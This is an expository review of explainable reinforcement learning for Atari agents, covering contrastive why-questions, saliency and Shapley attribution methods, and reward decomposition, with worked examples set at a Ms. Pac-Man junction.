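# Explaining the Choices of Sequential Decision Policies: Why-Explanations, Counterfactuals and Atari Games as a Test Environment

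## The questions people ask about a policy, and what an Atari agent sees

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, driving and medical treatment. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation it meets. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the agent chose a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is a young field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and finds no consensus among researchers on how to classify them.

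Many of the experiments use old Atari games, so it helps to know an Atari agent's inputs and outputs before asking why it acts as it does.

### The formal vocabulary

Researchers write the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state, s, is the situation at one moment. An action, a, is a move available to the agent. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward, r, is a number that the environment returns after each action. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

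The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now adds only about 0.37 to the return today.

A policy, π, maps each state either to one action or to a probability for every action. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Some networks output Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. Others output the action probabilities directly.

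Q-values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation. For the best possible play it runs:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · (largest Q-value in the next state) ]

The value of one step to the left includes everything the agent can expect to gain by playing on from there, so an explanation of the step alone will usually miss most of what the value measures.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

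Like a classifier, such as a network that labels photographs, a policy network takes in a set of features and gives one output. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this similarity allowed researchers to apply explanation tools for classifiers to policies almost unchanged. They also argue that the similarity is misleading, because the causes of an agent's action can lie in its past or future as well as in the current input.

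Their example is a small grid world. The agent must pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. Someone asks why the agent stepped right. A good answer might be that it picked up the blue key some time ago, that the blue lock lies many steps ahead in that direction, or that it prefers a fast route over a safe one. A list of the features of the current square that influenced the output would capture none of these reasons well.

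Delayed feedback makes an agent's choices even harder to explain. In a game, feedback on an action may come thousands of steps later, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) noted in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained the first deep networks to play from the screen. By then the agent has taken thousands of other actions, and the score does not record which of them earned the point.

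An Atari agent's moves are also harder to check than a classifier's outputs, which a person can compare with the right labels. Nobody has labelled the right move in every position of a video game, and the training procedure of Mnih and colleagues doesn't need such labels. It adjusts the network towards the reward just received plus the network's own earlier estimate of what the next state is worth. So when an explanation looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is bad or accurately describes a bad decision.

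Showing that a move was good is different from explaining why the agent chose it. In the usage Miller (2017) adopts in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, an account of why a decision is good is a justification, and it need not describe how the system actually reached the decision.

### What goes into an Atari agent and what comes out

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a program play Atari 2600 games. Mnih and colleagues used it to train a single network design on seven games. Textbooks still teach their method of preparing the screen images.

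The console produces a picture of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each picture grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 that roughly covers the playing area. They gave the network the last four squares as a stack so that it could detect motion. A single frame does not show velocity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, explains. For example, a still picture of a ghost in a corridor does not show whether the ghost is coming or going.

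Later work varies the details. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the console repeats that action in between. Four stacked inputs then cover 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second, and the network receives nothing older. If a power pill wore off two seconds ago, the network can detect this only from what the screen still shows.

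"State" in this literature thus means a small stack of greyscale images, or for some authors a single image, rather than the full condition of the game. The full condition is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory, which the ALE can also supply but which a screen-based agent never receives. Many different conditions of the game look the same on screen.

The agent acts through a joystick with one button. Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, part of the current ALE documentation, lists 18 actions, from doing nothing to moving diagonally while firing, and most games use fewer. The network of Mnih and colleagues passes the picture stack through two layers that pick out local patterns and one layer of 256 units, and ends in one output per action. A single pass estimates the Q-value of every action, so anyone asking about an action the agent did not take already has an estimate of its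 value.

The reward is the change in score. Scores differ hugely from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, counting any gain as +1 and any loss as −1. They acknowledged that their agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. An observer who explains this agent's long detour by the big bonus at the end is therefore citing a bonus whose size was never in the training signal.

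Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Any explanation of its choices based on something on the screen would then be false. To prevent such memorising, the current default setting gives the console a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen.

### A junction in Ms. Pac-Man

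The goal of Ms. Pac-Man is "to collect all of the pellets on the screen while avoiding the ghosts", according to the Farama Foundation's *Ms PacMan* page. A power pill turns the ghosts blue for a limited time, during which the player can eat them.

In a hypothetical scene, Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction. The right corridor leads to a power pill, but a ghost blocks it. The agent's network gives Q(left) = 8 and Q(right) = 3, and the agent goes left.

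The two numbers settle what the agent does. They do a poor job of explaining it, since "left, because 8 is more than 3" only restates the choice in figures. Being caught by the ghost subtracts nothing from the score, either. It ends a life and with it the chance of further points, so whatever the ghost contributes to that low 3 has to take the form of points the agent no longer expects to collect. A person who wants more than the figures can ask at least four things:

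1. What did the choice depend on?
2. What was it for?
3. What would have to differ for the agent to go right?
4. What would have happened had it gone right?

The first question has to be answered by testing the network, because the scene looks the same whatever the reason for the left turn. Almost anyone who looks at the scene will answer "the ghost", but that could easily be wrong. The network might be responding to the number of pellets on the left, or it might have learned to turn left at this junction regardless of what else is going on.

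The second question is about future rewards, such as pellets in the left corridor, or survival and the points it makes possible. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction that "why" can mean "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, or "what for?", which asks for a reason. The roundness of planets has a physical cause but no purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. An agent's move is closer to the ball bearing because it has a purpose, though that purpose comes from the reward the designers chose. Describing this purpose doesn't require supposing that the network thinks about anything.

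The first and third questions sound alike but can have different answers. Suppose the ghost vanished and Q(right) rose from 3 to 7 while Q(left) stayed at 8. The value of going right depended heavily on the ghost, yet the agent would still go left without it. For the agent to go right, something else would also have to change, such as the number of pellets on the left. "The ghost mattered" can therefore be true when "without the ghost it would have gone right" is false, though people often confuse the two claims.

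The network alone cannot answer the fourth question. Q(right) = 3 compresses a forecast into one number, which doesn't show whether the ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man at once or she slips past it, eats the pill and then eats the ghost. The forecast may also be wrong, particularly for moves the agent rarely makes. Answering the question requires playing the game on from the junction, or modeling it, and reporting a range of outcomes because the joystick is unreliable.

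### Does "why" already contain an alternative?

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that most earlier techniques explain why an agent chose a particular action. They offered a complementary technique that addresses "what if?" questions by producing a counterfactual state. If the agent takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ is a minimally changed version of s in which the policy chooses another action, a′. At the junction, s′ would be a nearly identical screen on which the agent goes right.

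Miller's review of work on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science makes this distinction hard to maintain. One of his main findings is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, not just why P happened. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, but the right answer depends on it. If Elizabeth opens the door, "because she was hot" answers someone who expected the door to stay shut. It doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is also a reason to do that. Similarly, "a ghost was in the right corridor" explains why the agent at the junction went left rather than right, but not why it went left rather than standing still.

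Miller also distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual, which many writers confuse. The foil is an alternative outcome, while the counterfactual is an alternative cause. For example, going right is the foil, and an empty right corridor is a counterfactual that may or may not lead the agent to go right.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) accepted this point in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They used Miller's three classes of question, which he based on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. "What?" questions require reasoning from associations, "how?" questions require reasoning about interventions, and "why?" questions require counterfactual reasoning about events that did not happen. Olson and colleagues now placed their technique under "why?", specifically "why not?".

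The new label changed how other methods were judged but not what the technique delivers, since the definition of a counterfactual state is the same in both papers. In the 2019 paper, the methods that explained why were those that mark the important regions of a screen, but in 2021 Olson and colleagues held that these methods do not identify the changes that a "why?" question calls for. Miller's scheme does not support the older label either, because it classifies what-if questions under "how?".

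Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber dispute the claim that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some questions are about a plain fact. People ask these out of curiosity, to learn how something fits into the world, and want an unbroken chain of causes. People ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. This seems right for game-playing agents too, since a newcomer watching Ms. Pac-Man may ask why she went left without having expected her to do anything else.

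Despite that objection, contrastive questions are useful in practice because they narrow what an explanation must include. Explaining why the agent chose left would require listing everything that contributed to the choice, whereas explaining why it chose left rather than right requires only the factors that make the difference, leaving out anything that affects both options equally. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which builds this idea into a formal causal model, argues that giving two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, does not answer a contrastive question. A user shown everything that Q(left) depends on, next to everything that Q(right) depends on, would still have to find the relevant differences.

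It is harder to know which foil the person has in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studied how people infer the foil when someone asks about an agent's action, and found that they work from the alternatives that become salient once the outcome is known. Language models diverged from this pattern, and the study suggests that chatbot users may need to state the foil outright. A joystick limits the possible foils, since there are at most 17 other actions to choose from. But Van Bouwel and Weber's scheme also includes contrasts between objects and between times, so the question might be why this agent went left when another agent goes right, or why it went left now when it went right a minute ago.

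Questions about a policy are better divided by what the investigator holds fixed and what she varies than into "why" and "what if", because those two categories overlap. The standard way to test whether a choice depended on the ghost is to blur or erase the ghost and watch the output, which uses a what-if experiment to answer a why-question. "What if?" also covers two quite different experiments, changing the scene and changing the move while leaving the scene alone.

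| Question at the junction | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did going left depend on? | The policy | Parts of the screen | The change in Q-values or action probabilities |
| What was it for? | The policy and the scene | Nothing; the expected reward is split up | The future rewards behind Q(left) = 8 |
| What would have to differ for it to go right? | The policy and the demanded action, right | The scene, as little as possible | A counterfactual state |
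| What would have happened had it gone right? | The scene, and the policy after the first move | The first move | A course of play and its score |

Two of these experiments involve changing the screen. The investigator tests dependence by changing the screen and measuring the effect on the output. She finds a counterfactual state by working in reverse, starting with the output she wants and searching for the smallest screen change that produces it.

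An account of the choice the agent actually made can be called a "why-explanation", whether it cites what the choice depended on or what it was for. Counterfactual explanations describe an alternative, either a counterfactual state or a counterfactual action. Here a counterfactual action is a move the agent did not make, examined for what would have followed. Olson and colleagues instead use the term for a′, the action that the policy does choose in the altered scene. The two senses are easy to confuse because both refer to "right" at the junction.

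### One decision or the whole policy

All four questions are about one decision at one junction. Explanations of single decisions are called local, and explanations of an agent's general behaviour are called global. Saulières adds a third category between them, explanations of a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. Local findings do not by themselves establish a global one, because the ghost may determine the agent's choice at this junction and have no influence at the next.

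One global approach replaces the policy with something readable, such as a decision tree trained to imitate it, but the imitation can be imperfect. Gajcin and Dusparic describe one tree that did not perform as well as the original policy. Making the tree deeper increased its reward but also made it harder to read.

Another approach is to summarise the policy by showing a person a few well-chosen moments of play. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir, ranks states by how much is at stake in them:

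I(s) = (largest Q-value in s) − (smallest Q-value in s)

If left and right are the only moves, the junction scores 8 − 3 = 5. Adding a third corridor with a Q-value of 1 raises the score to 7, although the choice between left and right is unchanged. Amir and Amir acknowledge this sensitivity to the number of actions. Sequeira and Gervasio proposed other selection criteria, such as how often the agent visits a state and how certain it is of its choice there.

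A summary of this kind shows what the agent does when much is at stake, but not why. Local explanations give reasons, but somebody must first decide which of many thousands of moments is worth explaining. In 2021 Olson and colleagues therefore treated the two as complementary. A summary method picks out the key moment, and a counterfactual state then shows what would have changed the agent's action there. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) similarly combines selected moments of Pac-Man agents' play with a breakdown of the score that the agent predicts for each move.

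## Explaining a choice by the parts of the screen it depended on

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen a policy's choice depended on at a given moment of play. The brighter a region is on the map, the more strongly it affects the network's output. Researchers often say that an agent "attends to" the bright regions, which means only that the output is sensitive to them.

These maps are useful partly because the basic methods work on an already trained agent without changing it, and don't need a list of the game's objects. They produce a map for every frame, so a person can watch a whole episode with the maps laid over it. They can also reveal a dependence that can't be seen by watching the agent play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on screens where a few pixels at the top gave away an expert's move. They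 could tell these agents from ordinary ones by their maps but not by their play.

### Blurring a region and running the network again

The agents in that work have two outputs. One, the actor, gives a raw score called a logit for each action. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The other output, the critic, estimates the return the agent can expect from the current state. To draw a map for one frame, Greydanus and colleagues go through four steps:

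1. Run the network on the frame and record the logits.
2. Blur a small region of the frame and leave everything else sharp.
3. Run the network again and score the region by how far the logits moved.
4. Repeat for regions all over the frame, then colour the frame by score.

The blur mixes two versions of the frame, the original and a smoothed copy:

blurred frame = original × (1 − M) + smoothed × M

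M is a mask that peaks at the chosen pixel and fades out over a few pixels around it. The score for the region is half the squared change in the logits, summed over the actions:

S = ½ · Σ (logit before − logit after)²

Applying the same procedure to the critic's estimate V gives a second map, scored by ½ · (V before − V after)². Greydanus and colleagues show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. They blur around every fifth pixel in each direction, so their 80-by-80 input requires about 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

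Blurring a region mostly removes information, whereas painting it grey, though simpler, adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. For example, blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the network has less information about where the ball is.

The older way to draw such a map uses the gradient, also called the Jacobian, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the output would change if that one pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient has a clean mathematical definition and takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. But the changes it measures don't correspond to anything in the game, where ghosts move, turn blue and disappear rather than become slightly brighter at a single pixel. Changing the screen in the direction of the gradient also tends to produce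 unrealistic images that the network was never trained on.

Greydanus and colleagues point out that their own score is also roughly a squared slope, but taken only in the direction of the blur. They hypothesise that this restriction makes their maps easier to read. They show the two kinds of map side by side, and the blur maps are plainly tidier. This is evidence that the blur maps are more legible, but a tidy map could still misrepresent the network.

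### The score at the junction

Suppose the network gives logits of 2.0 for left and 1.0 for right at the Ms. Pac-Man junction. The table shows what happens under three blurs.

| Region blurred | Logits (left, right) | Score S | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0 | – | 73% |
| The ghost | 0.5, 2.5 | 2.25 | 12% |
| A distant pill | 2.1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 77% |
| Some third region | 4.0, 3.0 | 4 | 73% |

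Blurring the ghost changes each logit by 1.5, so S = ½ · (1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. The agent now prefers right. Blurring the pill changes each logit by 0.1, so S = 0.01. So far the map would look sensible, with a bright ghost and a dark pill.

The blur in the last row raises both logits by 2, so its region scores 4, higher than the ghost, and is the brightest on the map. But the region has no influence on the choice, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the agent goes left exactly as often as before.

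Squaring also loses the direction of the effect. A blur that moved the logits to 3.5 and −0.5 would score 2.25, the same as the ghost, even though it would make the agent almost certain to go left. Scoring the probabilities instead would fix the first problem, but Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps. One possible reason is that when an agent is 99.9% sure of its move, its logits can change a lot while the probabilities barely change.

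### Scoring only what bears on the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method built to address this complaint. The paper's main example is a chess position in which White's best move is a quiet bishop move that traps two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's prospects collapse whatever move is played, so a score based on the total change marks the queen as important.

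SARFA starts from the Q-values and turns them into shares with a softmax. Its first ingredient, specificity, is the drop in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed:

Δp = (share of the chosen action before) − (share after)

Its second ingredient, relevance, looks at the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, works out the shares of the rest among themselves, and measures how much the removal reshuffles them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard distance-like quantity that is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K, which is low whenever either is low:

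K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

SARFA corrects both faults in the table when the logits at the junction are used as Q-values. With two actions, there is only one alternative to the chosen action, so the distribution over alternatives cannot change and K is 1. The region that raised both logits now correctly scores 0, and the ghost scores 0.76. The distant pill scores slightly below zero because blurring it made left a little more likely.

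The second ingredient is harder to defend. Suppose the example also has a third corridor leading up, with values of 2 for left, 1 for right and 1 for up, and blurring the ghost raises right to 4 and changes nothing else. Left's share falls from 58% to 11%. The ghost scores 0.55, whereas a feature that lowered left's share equally without favouring either alternative would score 0.63. SARFA scores the ghost lower because its effect falls on another action. But if somebody asks why the agent went left rather than right, the answer is that the ghost made right a bad move. Puri and colleagues deliberately play down a pawn in their chess position for the same reason: removing it improves a different move. Their definition suits the question "what makes this move work?" better than "why not the other one?"

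The evidence for SARFA is stronger in chess than in Atari. The Atari evidence consists of sample frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, on which SARFA's maps are visibly more focused than those of rival methods. In chess, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their marks better than the scores of two rival methods did. However, the players marked the pieces that matter for finding the right move, and the chess program's own evaluation may not have depended on the same pieces.

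Puri and colleagues acknowledge three limits. A method that removes features cannot show that an absence mattered, yet at the junction an empty left corridor might be the whole reason for going left. Removing features can also produce positions that the game does not allow, such as Pong without a paddle. Finally, scoring features one at a time ignores how they combine.

### What the maps suggested about three strong agents

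Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that beat human baselines at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, then watched saliency videos of the agents' play and described the strategies they thought the agents were using. These descriptions are interpretations, and I am less confident in them than in the agents' scores.

The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and the ball only faintly. After the shot, saliency centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent, and would not be robust against a different one. Before seeing the map, they had thought from the play that the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high.

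Another possible reading is that the network already holds the ball's path in memory. These agents have a memory layer that carries information from earlier frames, and the method blurs only the newest frame. A network could therefore depend heavily on the ball and still show little change when the ball is blurred. Greydanus and colleagues ran a preliminary test of memory by shrinking the memory vector by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball met the paddle, though they add that it may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

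In Space Invaders, the researchers examined whether the agent sprayed shots at dense clusters or targeted individual aliens. The actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent fired at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien shortly before the shot hit. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the agent aimed at the alien and then anticipated the reward. Maps from half-trained agents lacked this pattern, and those agents seemed to be firing upwards without a target.

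Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The critic's saliency map showed fairly little activity until, within 20 frames, the far left of the wall became salient and stayed so for the next 70. This was later than one would expect, because the future tunnel site should matter from early in the game. Greydanus and colleagues describe the change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

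I find their reading of weak agents the most instructive. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors, which change appearance as the dots disappear, and apparently used them as a proxy for Ms. Pac-Man's own position. The ghosts were not salient, so the obvious answer at the junction, "the ghost", would have been wrong for these agents. The map also prompted the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that being caught does not reduce the score.

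Anyone can check that last step by looking up the reward. "Aiming" and "tunneling mode" are names people gave to moving patches of colour, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen later argued that such interpretations often fail when tested.

### Features that only matter together

Suppose two ghosts block the right corridor, one behind the other, and the policy goes left. If only one ghost is blurred, the other still blocks the way, so the policy still goes left. Both ghosts therefore score zero, and the map shows no reason for going left.

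Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are features of the state, and v(C) is the output when the network has only the features in the set C. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the sets it could join:

φ(i) = Σ over sets C without i of [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

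Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.9 when it has information about one or both ghosts, and 0.3 when it has none. If the information is added one ghost at a time, the first ghost raises the probability by 0.6 and the second adds nothing. Each ghost's average contribution over the two possible orders is 0.3, and the two averages add up to the full difference of 0.6.

The hard part in a sequential setting is deciding what "without this feature" means. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) criticise earlier work that applied SHAP, a popular software package, to policies as though the features were independent. Filling in the missing features independently can create impossible states. For example, combining the column of one square with the row of another can place the agent inside a wall. Beechey and colleagues instead average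 over states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features.

Beechey and colleagues also separate a feature's contribution to the agent's action from its contribution to performance. For example, an agent at a road junction might turn left only if it sees a certain sign, even though the left and right routes are equally short. The sign completely explains the turn but contributes nothing to how well the agent does. They measure a feature's contribution to performance by hiding it in a given state, letting the agent act on the remaining features and recording the change in return.

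Attributions for the value estimate are different again and can mislead. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets zero attribution, even the two whose enemy marks force the agent to block. The red maps, which show the critic's saliency, could be blank over a decisive object for the same reason. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the scheme into separate accounts of behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

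Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for Atari because n features form 2ⁿ sets, and an Atari input has thousands of pixels. Beechey and colleagues worked with small games and suggested treating groups of features as one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains a network to predict the Shapley values directly. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact answers, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also stabilized on versions with up to 36 features, still far fewer than the pixels on an Atari screen, though nobody can compute the exact outcome values there to check the results.

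*ReShap* (2026) instead compresses Atari frames into 16 learned features and applies SHAP to those. This leaves a manageable 65,536 sets of features. But the features are not game objects such as ghosts or pills, so a person still has to work out what on the screen each one responds to.

### Building the map into the agent, or training a second network to draw it

All of these methods probe a finished network from outside. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a small attention module to the network, between the layers that pick out visual patterns and the layers that choose the action. The module gives each location a weight, which scales how much of the information from that location passes on, and it is trained with the rest of the network. The map shows the patch of screen behind each location with a brightness proportional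 to its weight. Because the network already computes these weights when it chooses an action, the map needs no extra runs.

The "free lunch" is that the agent plays about as well as the standard network. Over five training runs per game, it averaged 624 against the standard network's 618 in Breakout, 5,421 against 4,874 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 6,634 against 6,949 in Beam Rider. Scores varied too much for any of these differences to mean much. A second design with smaller patches produced sharper maps but scored lower.

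This is little help to someone who wants to understand an agent she already has, since she would have to train a new one and explain that instead. The weights are also applied before the layers that choose the action, so a high weight means that information got through, but the later layers may ignore it. Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with recordings of where human players look, and Saulières describes other work in which agents' maps grew more like human gaze during training. Both comparisons are interesting, but a network need not use the screen as people do.

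Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, leave the agent alone and train a second network, VisionMask, to draw maps for it. For every action VisionMask produces a mask, a map of values between 0 and 1 that decides which pixels to keep, and the game's plain background replaces the rest. The training pursues several goals at once:

- With only the pixels in the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action.
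- With the pixels in another action's mask, it should be drawn away from it.
- With only the pixels that a mask leaves out, it should have no preference among actions.
- Masks should be small, by default about a tenth of the screen.

This is contrastive in roughly the sense Miller's work calls for, because each alternative has its own map. It also tests pixels in combination, unlike blurring one spot at a time.

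In the reported results for Ms. Pac-Man, an agent shown only the masked screen picked its original action 98.7% of the time with VisionMask, 46.1% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 42.4% with SARFA. But VisionMask was optimised for nearly this test, and the other two maps were not designed to be used as masks. An earlier method that learns masks for image classifiers reached 97.6%, so learning a mask seems to account for most of the gap. In a simple highway-driving simulation the gap was much smaller, with SARFA at 97.6% and VisionMask at 98.1%.

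A more basic worry is that a mask that is enough to trigger an action may not show what triggered it on the full screen. A few pixels on an empty background form a picture the agent never saw in training, and the optimiser may find pixels that trigger the action only in such a picture. Results also depend on what fills the hidden pixels. When Zuo and colleagues filled them with blur instead of background on Super Mario screens, one of their main faithfulness scores dropped from 67.5 to 56.9.

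### From single pictures to measured patterns

Attribution maps are still a routine inspection tool. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for instance, uses them to check that a learned representation of Montezuma's Revenge responds to keys, doors and skulls. The more important change is that some researchers now treat the maps more carefully.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to the common practice of building an explanation from a few frames of one trained agent. They sum the saliency of each object's pixels, average these sums over a fixed set of 50 screens, and track the averages through training. Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output's score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total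 stays the same.

Ten agents were trained with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents' choices first came to depend more on the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks came to account for about 60% of the total importance for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn the policy directly. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO ended with similar scores, so this difference could not have been found by comparing scores alone.

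If the first pair depend so much on the bricks, recolouring the bricks should lower their scores more than those of A2C and PPO. It did. At points in training their scores fell almost to zero, while A2C and PPO performed as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which both had low saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. Gradient, smoothed-gradient and perturbation maps also showed the heavy weight on bricks.

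This is much better evidence than a striking picture, because the map led to a prediction that could have failed. But the finding is global, and the totals don't show why an agent moved left on a particular screen or what it was using the bricks for.

Researchers still have no known correct explanation of a single decision to check a method against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that a map of a deep network can be plausible, confident and wrong with no way to tell, because nobody independently knows how the network works. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can handle. On all 64 games they tested, the copy matches the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly. Because every part of the console is known, a researcher can use an attribution method to identify which byte of memory produced a given pixel, then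 check the result. So far they have shown this only in a small study of the path from joystick to screen. The test also covers only explanations of the console, so a method could pass it and still fail on the network that plays the game.

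## Explaining a choice by the rewards and outcomes it serves

A saliency map can show that the left turn at the junction depended on the ghost, but not what the agent stood to gain by turning. Two agents could respond to the same blue ghost, one to eat it and the other to avoid it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the example of a racing car that swerves, perhaps to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash. Training rewards an agent for what it collects over time, so on this view the reason for a move is its expected consequences.

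This also matches how people explain each other's behaviour. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people generally want to hear about goals, desires or rewards rather than the features behind a single action.

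Those facts about people don't show how a network works. A stronger argument is that many agents take the action with the largest Q-value. Expected reward determines their choices, so splitting it into parts gives the components of the decision itself, without blurring or removing anything.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

Juozapaitis and colleagues start by splitting the reward. The designer names the kinds of reward, such as pills and ghosts, and the environment reports each one separately. The agent learns one action value per kind and chooses by their sum:

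Q(s, a) = Q_pills(s, a) + Q_ghosts(s, a)

To explain a choice, they subtract the alternative's values from the chosen action's values, kind by kind. At the junction this might give:

| | Pills | Ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Right | 13 | −10 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −5 | +10 | +5 |

The right corridor offers more pills, but the ghost costs more than the extra pills are worth.

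A game with a dozen kinds of reward would produce a long list of differences. To shorten it, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action. At the junction the total is 5.
2. Take its advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that total. The ghost term, at 10, is enough alone.
3. Drop the smallest advantage from this set and add up the rest. Then report the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left, which shows why the dropped advantage was needed. At the junction nothing is left, so the pill term goes in.

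With only two kinds of reward, this does not shorten the explanation. But if five kinds differ by +6, +4, +1, −7 and −1, the disadvantages total 8, so it takes both +6 and +4 to outweigh them. Without the +4, the −7 alone would outweigh the +6. The explanation therefore keeps +6, +4 and −7 and leaves out +1 and −1.

Learning the separate values correctly is harder than it looks. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), lets each value assume that play will continue in the way that is best for its own kind of reward. The pill value would assume that Ms. Pac-Man goes on to chase pills whatever the ghosts do, while the ghost value would assume that she avoids ghosts whatever it costs in pills. No single way of playing achieves both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the largest total in the next state and use it to update every kind c:

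Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

They prove that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they tested a simple network on a grid world small enough to compute the correct values, and its error fell almost to zero.

When the HRA agent was directly below a treasure in that grid world, it failed by walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once, but the agent's gold value included gold that it could supposedly still fetch elsewhere before coming back for the treasure. The separate values were wrong about the future, but they explained the behaviour well because the agent was acting on them.

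A second test used Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires engines to land a rocket. Its reward includes shaping rewards, which a designer adds in small amounts to guide training. Near the landing pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the agent's choices, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. In HRA agents, the researchers also found large positive values for penalties that can only be negative, and traced the error to the training software's optimiser. A single Q-value would have hidden both problems. However, these are the developers' own case studies, and Lunar Lander is too large for them to check the explanations against exact values.

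A label like "ghosts" can also be misleading, because it names a kind of reward and not what the network detects on the screen. The weak Ms. Pac-Man agents that responded to corridors rather than ghosts could still have had a ghost value of −10 if the state of the corridors happened to predict danger.

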